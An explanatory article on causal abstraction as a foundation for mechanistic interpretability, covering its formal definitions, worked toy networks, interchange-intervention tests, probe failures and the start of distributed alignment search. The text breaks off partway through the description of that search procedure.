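# Causal abstraction of neural networks: imposing a chosen causal model or learning one from low-level data

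## Causal models, neural networks and abstraction

Causal abstraction is a theory of when a simple causal description of a system is correct, given a much more detailed one. For example, a physicist could in principle describe a litre of gas by the motion of each of its about 10²² molecules, while an engineer describes it by temperature and pressure. The engineer's description is useful because it correctly predicts the effects of acting on the gas, for instance by heating it. Causal abstraction defines exactly what makes such predictions correct, and it applies to any system with a detailed causal description, such as a climate, a brain or a computer program.

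Researchers can inspect every number and arithmetic step in a trained neural network, but they still mostly cannot explain in ordinary terms how it gets from input to output. Mechanistic interpretability is the field that looks for such explanations inside the network. *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2023) proposes the theory of causal abstraction as the foundation for that field. Under this proposal, a readable algorithm is a faithful account of a network if it is a causal abstraction of the network. A researcher can write the algorithm beforehand and either check the network against it or train a network until it complies. A researcher can also try to extract the algorithm from measurements. All three approaches use the same few definitions.

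### Causal models and interventions

A causal model consists of variables, each with a range of possible values and a mechanism, which is a function that computes the variable's value from the values of other variables. In a two-variable example from Geiger and colleagues, X is a digit from 0 to 9, and its mechanism sets it to 0. Y is true or false, and its mechanism is "true if X is greater than 5". Running the model gives X = 0 and Y = false. The causal graph has an arrow from X to Y because Y depends on X. Most models in this literature are acyclic, meaning that no variable affects itself through a chain of others, so the inputs determine everything else.

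An intervention replaces a variable's mechanism. A hard intervention replaces it with a constant. For example, setting Y to true gives X = 0 and Y = true, and removes the arrow from X to Y, so changing X to 7 or 2 no longer affects Y. A soft intervention replaces the mechanism with another function, such as "true if X is at most 5". This also gives Y = true at X = 0, but Y still depends on X and becomes false at X = 7.

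Intervening on a variable differs from observing it. In the original model, observing that Y is true implies that X is above 5, but setting Y to true reveals nothing about X. A causal model must correctly predict the results of such interventions, as well as the values that occur without them.

Some authors divide the variables into exogenous and endogenous ones. Exogenous variables represent outside conditions, and one full setting of them is called a context. The mechanisms compute the endogenous variables. In a neural network, the input serves as the context.

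### A trained network as a causal model

Take a very small network, which Geiger and colleagues use as an example. It receives two positive numbers, x₁ and x₂, and has three hidden units:

- Y₁ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂)
- Y₂ = ReLU(x₂ − x₁)
- Y₃ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂)

ReLU keeps positive numbers and turns negative ones into zero. The network computes the larger of its two inputs. Its output is Z = ½(Y₁ + Y₂ + Y₃), where Y₁, Y₂ and Y₃ are the hidden units. For the inputs 3 and 5, the hidden units take the values 0, 2 and 8, and the output is 5.

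This network is already a causal model. Its variables are the two inputs, the three hidden units and the output, and its mechanisms are the weights and ReLU functions. Intervening on a unit means overwriting its activation during the computation. If an experimenter sets Y₂ to 0 while the inputs stay at 3 and 5, the output becomes ½(0 + 0 + 8) = 4, which equals neither input.

Large networks work the same way, but researchers must choose how finely to divide them into variables. In *Parasite Features*, Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) model a transformer, the kind of network behind current language models, at one layer and one position in the text. The input determines a hidden vector of d numbers, which determines the output, and each of the d numbers is a variable in the causal graph. Another researcher might treat the whole vector as one variable. Either way, the model is deterministic,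 so the same input and intervention always give the same result.

Causal models of the economy or the weather are guesses about mechanisms that nobody can fully observe, and experiments on these systems are costly or impossible. Geiger and colleagues stress that with a neural network, an experimenter can read and set every variable with perfect precision. Lorenz and Tull (2026) write in *Causal and Compositional Abstraction* that the low-level model of a network is itself the object under study, not an approximation of some hidden truth. Experiments can therefore directly refute claims about a network's internals. They can't check those claims exhaustively, because even one real-valued unit has infinitely many possible settings, and a large model has far too many combinations of units to test them all.

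### When two routes agree

The modern definition of abstraction comes from Rubenstein, Weichwald and colleagues (2017), in *Causal Consistency of Structural Equation Models*. It relates a low-level model L to a high-level model H by means of two functions. The abstraction map, τ, takes a complete state of L and returns a state of H; for a gas it would take the motions of all the molecules and return the temperature and pressure. The intervention map, ω, takes an intervention on L and returns an intervention on H. For any low-level intervention i there are then two routes to a high-level result:

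1. Carry out i in L, let L run, and translate the resulting state upward with τ.
2. Translate i upward with ω, carry out the translated intervention in H, and let H run.

H is an exact transformation of L if both routes end in the same place for every allowed intervention:

τ(state of L after i) = state of H after ω(i)

Rubenstein and colleagues use models with random noise, so their equality holds between probability distributions over states. For a deterministic network, the equality holds between the states themselves.

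They add two conditions on ω. Every allowed intervention on H must be the translation of at least one allowed intervention on L. The map must also preserve order, so if one low-level intervention extends another by fixing further variables, their translations must be ordered the same way. Without the order condition, the distributions could match even though the high-level model describes an untouched system as manipulated. For example, suppose X₁ is random, X₂ always equals −X₁, and the high-level variable is their sum, which is always 0 without intervention. One could then pair "do nothing" in L with "set the sum to 0" in H.

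Whether a high-level model is exact depends as much on the list of allowed interventions as on the two maps. The next example shows a model that is exact for one list but wrong for a longer one.

### Total cholesterol fails and a difference works

Rubenstein and colleagues motivate their definition with an example from medicine. Researchers once treated total cholesterol as a cause of heart disease and assigned patients to diets that changed it. Some studies found that higher total cholesterol raised the risk of heart disease, while others found that it lowered the risk. On the later view, total cholesterol combines low-density lipoprotein (LDL), which is harmful, with high-density lipoprotein (HDL), which is protective.

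A toy version with invented numbers makes the failure exact. Let the low-level model have the variables LDL, HDL and risk, with the mechanism

risk = LDL − HDL

and let the proposed high-level model have only total cholesterol, which is LDL + HDL, and risk. Now set total cholesterol to 200. One low-level way of doing so is LDL = 150 and HDL = 50, which gives a risk of 100. Another is LDL = 100 and HDL = 100, which gives a risk of 0. Both translate to the same high-level intervention, so the high-level model must return a single risk for both, and whatever number it returns, the two routes disagree in at least one case. No cleverer choice of high-level mechanism can help, because the variable has already thrown away what the mechanism would need.

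The same arithmetic explains the conflicting studies. If every diet in one study leaves HDL at 50 and varies LDL, then risk = total − 100, so risk rises with total cholesterol. If the diets in another study leave LDL at 100 and vary HDL, then risk = 200 − total, so risk falls as total cholesterol rises. Total cholesterol is a good causal variable within either study, but not when the interventions include both kinds of diet.

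If the difference D = LDL − HDL replaces the total, with the high-level mechanism risk = D, setting D to 100 is still ambiguous at the low level, since the (LDL, HDL) pairs (150, 50), (200, 100) and (130, 30) all achieve it. But every such pair gives a risk of 100, so interventions at the two levels always agree on the risk.

The same paper proves a more general theorem. If many low-level causes act linearly on many low-level effects, the average of the causes is a valid high-level cause of the average effect, provided that each cause contributes the same total amount to the effects. LDL and HDL contribute +1 and −1, so adding or averaging them fails. Their difference works because it weights each by its effect. The right variable is easy to find in this toy example because the formula for risk is already known, but finding one without the formula is much harder.

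### Stricter definitions

Beckers and Halpern (2018), in *Abstracting Causal Models*, accepted the requirement that the two routes agree but showed that the choice of probabilities can make unrelated models exact transformations of each other. Suppose any two deterministic models each have a probability distribution that puts all its weight on a single context, and only the empty intervention is allowed. Each model then has only one state with nonzero probability, and mapping every state of one model to that state of the other gives an exact transformation in either direction.

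To fix this, they define the uniform transformation, which must hold for every probability distribution over the low-level contexts. They prove that this requirement is equivalent to one that doesn't involve probability, namely that there is a function from low-level contexts to high-level contexts under which the two routes give the same result in every context.

That still leaves too much freedom in ω. For example, suppose two models each have binary variables X₁ and X₂. In the first, X₁ causes X₂, which copies its value, and in the second the variables are independent. If the only allowed interventions are "set X₁ to x" in the first model and "set both to x" in the second, the two variables are equal after any intervention in either model. Each model is then a uniform transformation of the other, even though only the first has a causal link. Beckers and Halpern therefore derive ω from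 τ instead of letting the modeller choose it. Under their rule, a low-level intervention translates to a high-level one if τ maps the set of low-level states that the first leaves possible exactly onto the set of high-level states that the second leaves possible. If no high-level intervention fits, the low-level one has no translation. They also require every high-level state to be the image of some low-level state, so that the supposedly simpler model cannot contain extra possibilities. The resulting relation is called a τ-abstraction.

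Strong abstraction removes the modeller's one remaining choice, which interventions to allow. Every intervention on the high-level model must have a low-level counterpart, and the routes must give the same result for every low-level intervention that the rule can translate. One of Beckers and Halpern's examples shows how this can fail. It describes an object by its velocity, height and mass at the low level, and by its kinetic and potential energy at the high level. Fixing the mass alone leaves every combination of energies possible, since velocity and height can still vary, so the rule translates it as "do nothing". But if the object has velocity 1 and height 1, changing its mass from 1 to 2 doubles both energies, so strong abstraction fails. If the modeller allows only interventions that set velocity, height and mass together, the high-level model is still a sensible τ-abstraction.

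The cholesterol difference passes the same check, but only because the model does not permit negative levels. Fixing HDL at 50 then restricts D to values from −50 upward. The intervention has no translation, because D is neither completely free nor fixed at a single value, so it cannot cause a disagreement. If the model permitted negative levels, fixing HDL would leave D completely free and the rule would translate the intervention as "do nothing". Strong abstraction would then fail, because the risk does change. Interventions on part of a group often cause this kind of problem. Zhang (2024), in the short survey *Causal Abstraction in Model Interpretability*, credits Massidda and colleagues with extending the theory to soft interventions in 2023, partly for this reason. Fixing HDL while LDL varies is a soft intervention on D, since it changes the mechanism that produces D without holding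 D constant.

### Constructive abstraction

Constructive abstraction is the version that matters most for neural networks. It is a strong abstraction in which each high-level variable has a separate group of low-level variables, and τ computes the high-level variable's value from that group alone. The high-level model omits low-level variables outside these groups. Beckers and Halpern's example is a vote by 99 people in three groups of 33, where members of a group respond alike to campaign advertisements. The high-level model keeps the number of yes votes in each group but records the winner instead of the overall count. Setting all 33 votes in a group translates to setting the group's total, but setting only one person's vote has no translation.

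Geiger and colleagues show that any such grouping breaks down into three operations: removing variables, merging several variables into one, and merging several values of a variable into one. To illustrate, they remove Y₃ from the small maximum-finding network, merge Y₁ and Y₂, and reduce the merged pair to a yes-or-no variable B, which records whether x₁ is the larger input. The resulting high-level algorithm compares the inputs and outputs x₁ if B is true and x₂ otherwise.

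This algorithm gives the same output as the network on every input. Geiger and colleagues call it a constructive abstraction, but an intervention on the merged pair shows that it is not. If the inputs stay at 3 and 5 while Y₁ is set to 4 and Y₂ to 0, the values they take for the inputs 5 and 1, the network outputs ½(4 + 0 + 8) = 6. In the algorithm, the same intervention makes B true, so the output is x₁, which is 3.

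The network adds the gap between its inputs to their sum and halves the result, rather than selecting one input. A high-level model with the variable G = Y₁ + Y₂, which keeps the size of the gap, and the mechanism Z = ½(x₁ + x₂ + G) gives 6 in the same test. It agrees with the network whenever an intervention sets Y₁ and Y₂ together. Selecting the larger input and using the gap both give the maximum, so input-output testing cannot distinguish the two algorithms.

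Geiger and colleagues also build a larger example by hand. The input is two pairs of shapes, and the correct output is "true" if both pairs match or neither does. The natural algorithm has two intermediate variables, one for whether each pair matches. They choose the network's weights so that four units of the first hidden layer carry one variable and the other four carry the other. With three shapes, there are 81 inputs and 81³, or 531,441, interventions that set both intermediate variables. They confirm in code that the network and the algorithm agree in every case.

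That count is finite because the authors set the units only to activations that some input produces. Such settings are called interchange interventions, and most experiments on networks use only these. Sutter and colleagues state that they test a restricted variant, since full constructive abstraction covers every intervention that has a translation. The requirement of separate groups is also hard to meet in practice, because trained networks often spread a concept over many units and use the same units for several concepts. Researchers therefore usually apply an alignment map first, which is an invertible change of coordinates after which separate groups may exist.

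### Approximate and mechanism-level abstraction

Exact agreement is rare outside constructed examples. Beckers, Eberhardt and Halpern (2019), in *Approximate Causal Abstraction*, discuss a model of El Niño that Chalupka and colleagues learned from maps of wind and sea temperature over the equatorial Pacific. One state of its high-level temperature variable corresponds to what climatologists call El Niño, but the model's predictions only roughly match the low-level outcomes. Beckers and colleagues measure this mismatch by the largest distance between the results of the two routes over all allowed interventions and contexts, using the translation of contexts that makes this largest distance smallest. If the resulting distance is at most α, the high-level model is an α-approximate abstraction. When α = 0, this is the same as exact τ-abstraction.

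In the cholesterol example, suppose the total can be set to 200 only in the two ways above, which give risks of 100 and 0. The best single prediction is 50, which is off by 50 in both cases. If every non-negative split of 200 is possible, the risk ranges from −200 to 200, so the best prediction is 0 and its worst error is 200.

Measuring error by the worst case can be too pessimistic. Beckers and colleagues point out that nobody who sets a room to 70°F intends one corner to be scorching and the rest freezing, even if the average is 70°F. They therefore also define an average error, which weights each low-level intervention by how likely it is to be the one that carries out the high-level intervention. If nine diets in ten reach a total of 200 with (150, 50) and the tenth with (100, 100), a model that predicts a risk of 100 is wrong by 10 on average and by 100 at worst. Geiger and colleagues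 generalise this by letting the user choose a measure of similarity between states, a distribution over interventions, and a statistic such as the mean. The usual score for neural networks, the share of tested interventions on which the network and the algorithm give the same output, is one instance.

Any such score depends on those choices and on which abstraction maps are considered. *Validating Causal Abstraction Metrics on Simulated Complex Systems* (2026) uses structural properties to determine which maps are permissible, and separately derives the error measure only from the requirement that the two levels give consistent results. A low error provides little evidence if the map should not have been permitted.

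Lorenz and Tull have recently proposed mechanism-level abstraction, a stricter condition than constructive abstraction. The definitions above compare the results of interventions on whole models, and this condition also compares the models' parts. Each high-level mechanism must correspond to a definite arrangement of low-level mechanisms, and the two routes must agree for that piece taken alone. In the maximum-finding network, Y₁ and Y₂ would form the piece that computes the gap, and Y₃ and the output unit would form the piece that computes the final answer. Lorenz and Tull characterise the condition mathematically but leave open how often ordinary examples of abstraction meet it.

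### Testing, training and learning the variables

Abstraction is a relation among a low-level model, a high-level model and a map between them. Rubenstein and colleagues observe that one can fix any two of these and ask what the third must be like. Research on neural networks divides along similar lines, and the different lines of research are easy to confuse because they share a vocabulary and often the same equations.

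In testing, a researcher starts with a finished network and a chosen algorithm, then checks whether some map makes the algorithm an abstraction of the network. With the maximum-finding network, the researcher would propose "compare and select", intervene on Y₁ and Y₂, get 6 where the algorithm gives 3, and reject the proposal. Testing doesn't change the network's weights. Even when the researcher uses machine learning to find the map, gradient descent adjusts only the map.

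Training a network to follow a causal model also starts with a chosen algorithm, but it changes the network's weights. A researcher who wanted a network that actually compares and selects would assign certain units to the variable B and penalise the network whenever an intervention on those units gave a different output from the algorithm's. Lorenz and Tull describe this use of abstraction as a way to obtain models that are interpretable by design. If the training succeeds, the result applies to the new network and is not evidence that a network trained in the ordinary way would have arrived at the same algorithm.

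To learn the variables, the researcher starts without a chosen algorithm. From low-level measurements, such as a network's activations or temperatures on a grid, the researcher has to find the high-level variables, the map to them and often the mechanisms among them. In the small network, this would mean discovering from records of Y₁, Y₂ and Y₃ that a gap and a sum are useful high-level variables. In *Unsupervised Causal Abstractions Discovery*, Saulus, Lacoste-Julien and Sridhar (2026) note that applications of causal abstraction have so far mostly tested models proposed by an expert, and they set out to learn the high-level model directly. Because only the measurements are given, many combinations of variables and map may fit them equally well. Getting a single answer requires further assumptions, for example about how simple the high-level causal graph is, and the reliability of the answer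 depends on those assumptions.

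## Testing a chosen causal model by swapping internal states

To test an algorithm against a trained network, a researcher needs interventions whose high-level meaning is clear beforehand. Copying a unit's value from another input meets this requirement, because the algorithm's value for that input determines what the copied number should represent. If the researcher instead overwrote the unit with an arbitrary number, nothing would determine which high-level value that number represented. The earlier test of the maximum-finding network swapped in copied values, giving Y₁ and Y₂ their values for the inputs 5 and 1.

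Such a swap is an interchange intervention, also called activation patching. It needs a model M, a base input b, a source input s and a set of internal variables V:

IntInv(M, b, s, V) = output of M on b, with V fixed to the value it takes on s

In the short talk *Theories and Tools for Mechanistic Interpretability via Causal Abstraction*, Geiger (2023) contrasts these swaps with activation steering, which pushes activations in a chosen direction. A swap uses only values that the network produces for some real input, but the combination of swapped and unswapped values can be one that no real input produces.

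The test performs the same swap in both models. In the high-level model H it sets a variable X to its source value, and in the network L it does the same to Π(X), the group of units that supposedly carries X. Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks*, define interchange intervention accuracy as the share of swaps on which the two outputs agree:

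accuracy = (1/n²) × Σ over all b, s of [ IntInv(H, b, s, X) = κ(IntInv(L, b, s, Π(X))) ]

Here n is the number of possible inputs, and the square bracket equals 1 if the equality holds and 0 otherwise. The function κ translates the network's output into a high-level output, for instance by picking the most probable label. The order of a pair matters because swapping from s into b is a different experiment from swapping from b into s.

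For most networks, n² pairs are far too many to test, so researchers test a random sample, which adds sampling error. *PLOT* (2026), a paper on locating variables in networks, cautions that a high score supports the proposed match on the tested pairs but doesn't by itself establish an exact abstraction.

### A network that is right on every input and fails six swaps

Geiger and colleagues illustrate the test with a network small enough to check completely. It computes "a and b" for two inputs that are 1 (true) or 0 (false), using two hidden units:

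- h₁ = 0.45a + 0.05b
- h₂ = 0.05a + 0.5b

The output is true if h₁ + h₂ exceeds 1. The sum is 1.05 for the input (1, 1), 0.50 for (1, 0), 0.55 for (0, 1) and 0 for (0, 0), so the network is right on all four inputs.

The proposed algorithm copies a into variable V₁ and b into variable V₂, then outputs "V₁ and V₂". The alignment assigns h₁ to V₁ and h₂ to V₂. With four inputs there are 16 ordered pairs for each variable, which makes 32 swaps. In six of them the algorithm outputs true and the network outputs false. Their outputs match in the rest, so the accuracy is 26/32, or 81.25%.

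| Swapped | Base (a, b) | Source (a, b) | h₁ | h₂ | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| V₁ | (0, 1) | (1, 1) | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| V₁ | (1, 1) | (1, 0) | 0.45 | 0.55 | 1.00 |
| V₁ | (0, 1) | (1, 0) | 0.45 | 0.50 | 0.95 |
| V₂ | (1, 1) | (0, 1) | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| V₂ | (1, 0) | (1, 1) | 0.45 | 0.55 | 1.00 |
| V₂ | (1, 0) | (0, 1) | 0.45 | 0.50 | 0.95 |

The cause is the two weights of 0.05. For the input (1, 1), h₁ contributes 0.45 + 0.05 and h₂ contributes 0.05 + 0.5. The sum is 1.05, which exceeds the threshold of 1 only because h₁ includes 0.05 from b and h₂ includes 0.05 from a. In the first row, h₂ comes from an input where a is 0, so the sum loses 0.05 and is exactly 1, which doesn't exceed the threshold. In the second row, h₁ comes from an input where b is 0, and the sum again loses 0.05. In the third row, both contributions are missing. The last three rows produce the same hidden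 values by swapping h₂ instead of h₁.

No ordinary input produces any of these three combinations of hidden values, so checking the inputs one by one cannot reveal the problem. A single update with the training method described later raises the accuracy to 100%.

### Information that a network contains but does not use

Before swaps became common, researchers mostly studied internal states with probes. A probe is a simple model, usually linear, that learns to predict some quantity from a network's activations. Probes would not reveal a problem in the conjunction network. Unit h₁ is at least 0.45 when a is true and at most 0.05 when it is false, so a threshold between those values recovers a perfectly, and the same works for h₂ and b. The swaps still fail because the rest of the network doesn't apply such thresholds to the units.

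Larger networks show much wider gaps between what probes can recover and what swaps change. Huang and Chang (2025), in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, trained a 12-layer vision transformer to count between one and ten objects in an image. The model divides the image into patches and keeps a vector of activations for each patch, plus one for a summary token from which it reads the answer. In the final layers, a probe on an object's patch recovers the total count with over 90% accuracy, but swapping that patch's activations doesn't change the answer. A probe on the summary token passes 90% accuracy in the middle layers, but swapping the token's activations has an effect only in the final layers. In the middle layers, probes on object patches recover the count poorly, but swapping object-patch activations from an image with two objects into an image with one changes the answer from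 1 to 2.

That last result doesn't mean that the patch carries the count. In a further test, Huang and Chang copied a patch from an image with three objects into an image with one, and the answer rose to 2 but never to 3. A causal model in which the patch holds the total would predict 3, so it would fail this test. A swap that changes the output is much weaker evidence for an algorithm than a swap that produces the output the algorithm predicts.

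The way researchers fit a probe can produce a misleading direction. In *Pretty Linear Liars*, Emneby, Yocum and Allen (2026) predicted people's birth years from activations of the language model Llama-2-7B on 8,000 prompts. In a prompt about one person, they then replaced only the activation's component along the probe's direction with the component from a prompt about a source person born in a different decade. An ordinary least-squares probe left only about 7% of the variance in birth years unexplained on the prompts used to fit it. But after the swap, the squared error between the model's expected decade and the source person's decade averaged 13.7, the same as with no intervention. A probe with a penalty on large weights decoded worse, leaving 25% unexplained, but cut the error to 7.1. Training a direction on the results of swaps cut it to 6.4.

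Emneby and colleagues explain the failure with a formula for the probe's weight on each principal direction of the activations:

weight = covariance with the target / (variance along the direction + λ/n)

where λ is the strength of the penalty and n here is the number of samples. Without a penalty, a direction along which the activations hardly vary can get a huge weight from a tiny accidental covariance. Swapping along it then hardly moves the activations at all. Overfitting might explain the Llama result, since the model has 4,096 activations at that site and the probe saw only 8,000 examples. But the same thing happened in a small transformer for which they could enumerate every sequence of up to eight symbols, so there was no sampling noise to overfit.

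A swap along a probe's direction may fail because the network uses the same information along a different direction. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) reports a related result in a task about truthful and deceptive answers, where changing features that only the probe relied on altered the probe's output but not the model's behaviour.

### From natural language inference to beliefs in stories

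Geiger and colleagues present their work as an extension of a 2021 analysis by Geiger, Lu, Icard and Potts, which applied such tests to natural language inference, the task of deciding how the meanings of two sentences are related. The 2021 analysis used a corpus of sentences with several quantifiers, such as "every" and "some", labelled by a tree-structured causal model. That model combines relations between words into relations between phrases and finally between whole sentences, so the researchers had a definite algorithm to look for. A network based on BERT, a pretrained language model, had state-of-the-art accuracy on the task and implemented parts of the tree, while a simpler baseline network showed no such structure.

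The early studies looked for the largest set of inputs on which every swap succeeded. Later studies mostly report the percentage of swaps that succeed.

Prakash, Shapira and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models Use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs*, used swaps to test a detailed algorithm in a much larger model, Llama-3-70B-Instruct. In their stories, two characters each fill a container without seeing what the other does. For example, Bob fills a bottle with beer, then Carla fills a cup with coffee. The model should answer "coffee" when asked what Carla believes the cup contains, and "unknown" when asked what Bob believes it contains. It answers 95% of such questions correctly, and 92% when the story also states who can observe whom. Each swap experiment uses 80 pairs of stories for which the model answers correctly, so a failed swap can't be due to a mistake on the original stories.

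Their proposed causal model works by position:

1. Label each character, container and drink as first or second in the story.
2. Attach to each drink's label the labels of its character and container.
3. Form the same pair of labels for the character and container in the question, find the drink with the matching pair, and retrieve that drink's label.
4. Use the label to retrieve the drink's name.

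For Carla and the cup, the pair is (second, second), which leads to the second drink, coffee. Prakash and colleagues call each retrieval a lookback.

Their test of the last step is the most informative. The source story puts Carla and her cup first and uses new drinks, so that the correct answer is "tea". The experimenters copy the activations at the last token of the prompt from the source run into the base run. If these activations already contain the drink's name, the answer should change from "coffee" to "tea". If they contain only the label "first", the model should look up the first drink of the base story and answer "beer", which is wrong for both prompts. Swaps in layers 34 to 52 consistently gave "beer", which could not result from copying an answer from one run to the other. Swaps after layer 56 gave "tea" in all 80 cases.

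To test the pairing of labels, they used a source story with the same two sentences in reverse order, and copied the activations at each drink's name to the same name in the base story. If the activations carry only the name, the answer should not change, but if they carry the labels, the model should now answer "beer" to the question about Carla's cup. This effect was strongest in layers 33 to 38.

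Another test swaps the activations at the names of the characters and containers to find where the labels originate. The causal model predicts no change in the answer, because the labels attached to the drinks and those in the question would change together and still match. If the experimenters hold the activations at the drinks fixed, the labels should no longer match and the answer should switch to the other drink. Both predictions held, the second in layers 20 to 34.

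The causal model doesn't specify layers, so Prakash and colleagues found these ranges by testing every layer. Any one range might be a lucky choice, but together the ranges follow the order in which the algorithm uses the information: labels first, then pairs, then the drink's label and finally its name.

When the story states that one character can observe the other, Prakash and colleagues propose a third lookback, in which an identifier at the sentence about visibility lets later tokens retrieve what the observed character knows. Swapping the states at that sentence alone works in layers 10 to 23, and swapping those at the question and answer tokens alone works after layer 31. Between these ranges, only swapping both works, as expected if two copies of an identifier must match. Prakash and colleagues could not determine exactly what this lookback retrieves, but they suggest it is the observed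 character's label.

The main results also held in Llama-3.1-405B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct. In Llama-3-70B-Instruct, some of the swaps worked at similar layers on BigToM, an existing set of more varied stories. However, the label for the answer occupied different directions in the activations than in the simple stories. The evidence therefore supports a shared algorithm, but not a single place in the network from which beliefs could be read for any text.

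### What a score of 80 per cent means

The conjunction network scores 81.25%, but a network that always answered false would score 75%, because the algorithm's output is false in 24 of the 32 swaps. Swaps that had no effect would also score 75%, because the output should stay the same as for the base input in 24 swaps. Of the eight swaps that should change the answer, the network gets four right. The score also depends heavily on how the output rule treats a sum of exactly 1. If that sum counted as true, four of the six failures would disappear and the score would be 94%.

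A partial score could mean that the algorithm is right for most inputs, or that it is misleading for all of them. Pîslar, Magliacane and Geiger (2025), in *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks*, investigate this with GPT-2 small, an early language model, which they trained to add three numbers X, Y and Z, each from 1 to 10. One candidate algorithm computes X + Y first. If the base input is 4 + 2 + 8, where X + Y is 6, and the source input is 3 + 9 + 7, where X + Y is 12, swapping the source's 12 into the base makes the algorithm output 12 + 8 = 20. Rival algorithms add another pair first, keep one number separate, or compute the whole sum in one step.

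Tests that used learned rotations to locate each variable showed that all three numbers were still separate through layer 4 and that only the total remained at layer 11. Between those layers, every algorithm with real intermediate steps had a partial score. The one-step algorithm scored 100% at every layer, but it is trivial because its only internal variable is the answer.

Pîslar and colleagues therefore combine algorithms by assigning each input to one of them. For example, a combined model might compute X + Y first when X is small and Y + Z first when X is larger. They measure a combination's strength by the share of inputs it doesn't assign to the trivial algorithm. To build a combination, they test the swaps between every pair of inputs, then repeatedly pick the algorithm that covers the most remaining inputs at a required accuracy. In the addition task, combinations covered more inputs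 than single algorithms when the required accuracy was 90% or higher.

The second task is to evaluate 64 short logical expressions that use "and", "or" and "not". When the required accuracy was 100%, no single algorithm covered more than half of the inputs at layer 10, but one combination of algorithms covered 75% and another covered 88%. When the required accuracy was 80%, every algorithm and every combination covered all the inputs, so 80% accuracy couldn't distinguish between any of the competing explanations in this experiment.

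The gain has a drawback, since a combination has more freedom to fit the results. The procedure chooses the groups using the same swaps it then scores, and it counts only swaps between inputs in the same group. It also returns a list of inputs rather than a rule for which inputs belong together.

### Sorting inputs by whether the hypothesis holds

Li, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Bucketing the Good Apples*, look for such a rule. They keep only inputs that the network answers correctly and link two inputs if the swaps between them match the algorithm in both directions. They then search the resulting graph for a large group in which at least 98% of pairs are linked. Finally, they train a classifier to predict whether a new input belongs to the group and examine which features it relies on.

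The first test uses GPT-2 small trained on a logic task of the form "(A and B) or C", which it solves with 99.7% accuracy. The hypothesis that one particular site holds the final answer scores about 78%. Swaps mostly succeed between inputs with the same value of "A and B" and fail between inputs with different values. A site that carries only C would behave this way. When "A and B" is false, the answer equals C, so the site appears to hold the answer. When "A and B" is true, the answer is always true, so swaps between these inputs should never change it.

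The size of the score also fits. If A, B and C are each true half the time and the site carries exactly C, a swap fails when "A and B" is true for only one of the two inputs and C is false in the source. This happens with probability 2 × ¼ × ¾ × ½, or 18.75%, so the expected score is 81.25%. The conjunction network has the same score, even though its units carry the right variables with a slight leak and this site carries the wrong variable.

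Li and colleagues then added "A and B" as a separate variable and repeated the procedure on it, which separated A from B. They recovered the whole algorithm starting from only the output. The result also favours "(A and B) or C" over "(A or C) and (B or C)". Input-output tests cannot distinguish these two formulas because they are logically equivalent.

In a second experiment, Gemma-2-2B-Instruct reads ten sentences about people filling containers and names the person who filled a given container. The hypothesis is that the model stores the position of the relevant sentence and uses it to look up the name. Only 24% of pairs were linked, but the procedure showed that the hypothesis holds mainly for the first three sentences and the last one. When inputs are selected by position alone, 90% of swaps succeed. Selecting them with a classifier that uses the model's internal features raises this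 to 98%, so position doesn't fully explain where the hypothesis works.

The third experiment shows how a high score within a group can mislead. Li and colleagues searched Llama-3.1-8B's activations for a part that holds the language spoken in a city but not its country or time zone. Overall accuracy was 14.3%, but the method found one group of English-speaking cities and one of Spanish-speaking cities, each with about 98% accuracy. Swapping the language between two English-speaking cities should leave the answer as English, so an intervention that did nothing would also pass. The researchers treat the groups as evidence that the proposed variable has failed, because swaps between different languages, which should change the answer, mostly don't work.

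## Finding where in a network a variable is stored

A swap test may fail only because the researcher chose the wrong place to make the swap. In the experiments on beliefs in stories, the researchers swapped all the activations at a token and found the right layers by trying each one. That approach cannot separate two variables stored at the same token and layer. Separating them requires swapping one part of an activation vector and keeping the rest.

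### Why single neurons are often the wrong units

The obvious parts to test are the neurons, the individual numbers that make up the vector. One problem is that there are too many groups of neurons to test, since there are about 600 million ways to choose 16 neurons out of 32. In *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (Geiger, Wu and colleagues, 2023), testing one group in a small network took about a second, so testing all 600 million would take about 19 years.

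A more serious problem is that every group may be wrong, because networks often spread a concept over many neurons. Geiger and colleagues trace this idea to the neural network research of the 1980s. The linear representation hypothesis is a more specific version, which holds that a network encodes each concept as a direction in its activation space. Most current intervention methods rely on this hypothesis, as Kim (2026) points out in *Non-linear Interventions on Large Language Models*. A direction is a weighted combination of neurons, and it matches a single neuron only if all the other weights are zero. If the hypothesis is right, a researcher can rotate the coordinate system until its axes line up with the concepts, then swap single coordinates.

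### A rotation by 20 degrees

Geiger and colleagues illustrate this with another network that computes "a and b" for inputs that are 1 or 0. Its two hidden neurons mix the inputs much more than those of the earlier conjunction network:

- h₁ = 0.94a − 0.34b
- h₂ = 0.34a + 0.94b

The network outputs "true" if h₁ + h₂ − 1.8 is above 0. This quantity is 0.08 for the input (1, 1) and negative for the other three inputs, so the network is always right.

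The proposed algorithm again copies a into V₁ and b into V₂, then outputs "V₁ and V₂". Suppose a researcher assigns h₁ to V₁ and replaces h₁'s value on the base input (0, 1) with its value on the source input (1, 1). With the matching swap on V₁, the algorithm outputs true. The network computes 0.60 + 0.94 − 1.8 = −0.26 and outputs false, so the test fails.

Now describe the same hidden state along axes turned by 20°:

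- y₁ = 0.94h₁ + 0.34h₂
- y₂ = −0.34h₁ + 0.94h₂

This undoes the mixing, so y₁ equals a and y₂ equals b. The base has coordinates (0, 1) and the source (1, 1). Swapping y₁ gives (1, 1), and turning the axes back gives h₁ = 0.60 and h₂ = 1.28. The output is 0.60 + 1.28 − 1.8 = 0.08, which counts as true, as the algorithm predicts. All 32 swaps of y₁ and y₂ succeed. Two of the 32 swaps of h₁ and h₂ fail, so a researcher who tested only neurons would have rejected an algorithm that the network implements exactly.

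*Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) treats swapping neurons as the special case where the rotation leaves the activations unchanged.

### How the search works

In this example the weights reveal the right angle. For a trained network with hundreds or thousands of neurons per layer, Geiger and colleagues learn the rotation by gradient descent, a method they call distributed alignment search. Each training step for a variable X goes as follows:

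1. Pick a base input and a source input. Run the high-level model on the base with X set to its source value, and record the output.
2. Run the network on both inputs up to the chosen layer. This gives two activation vectors, h_b for the base and h_s for the source.
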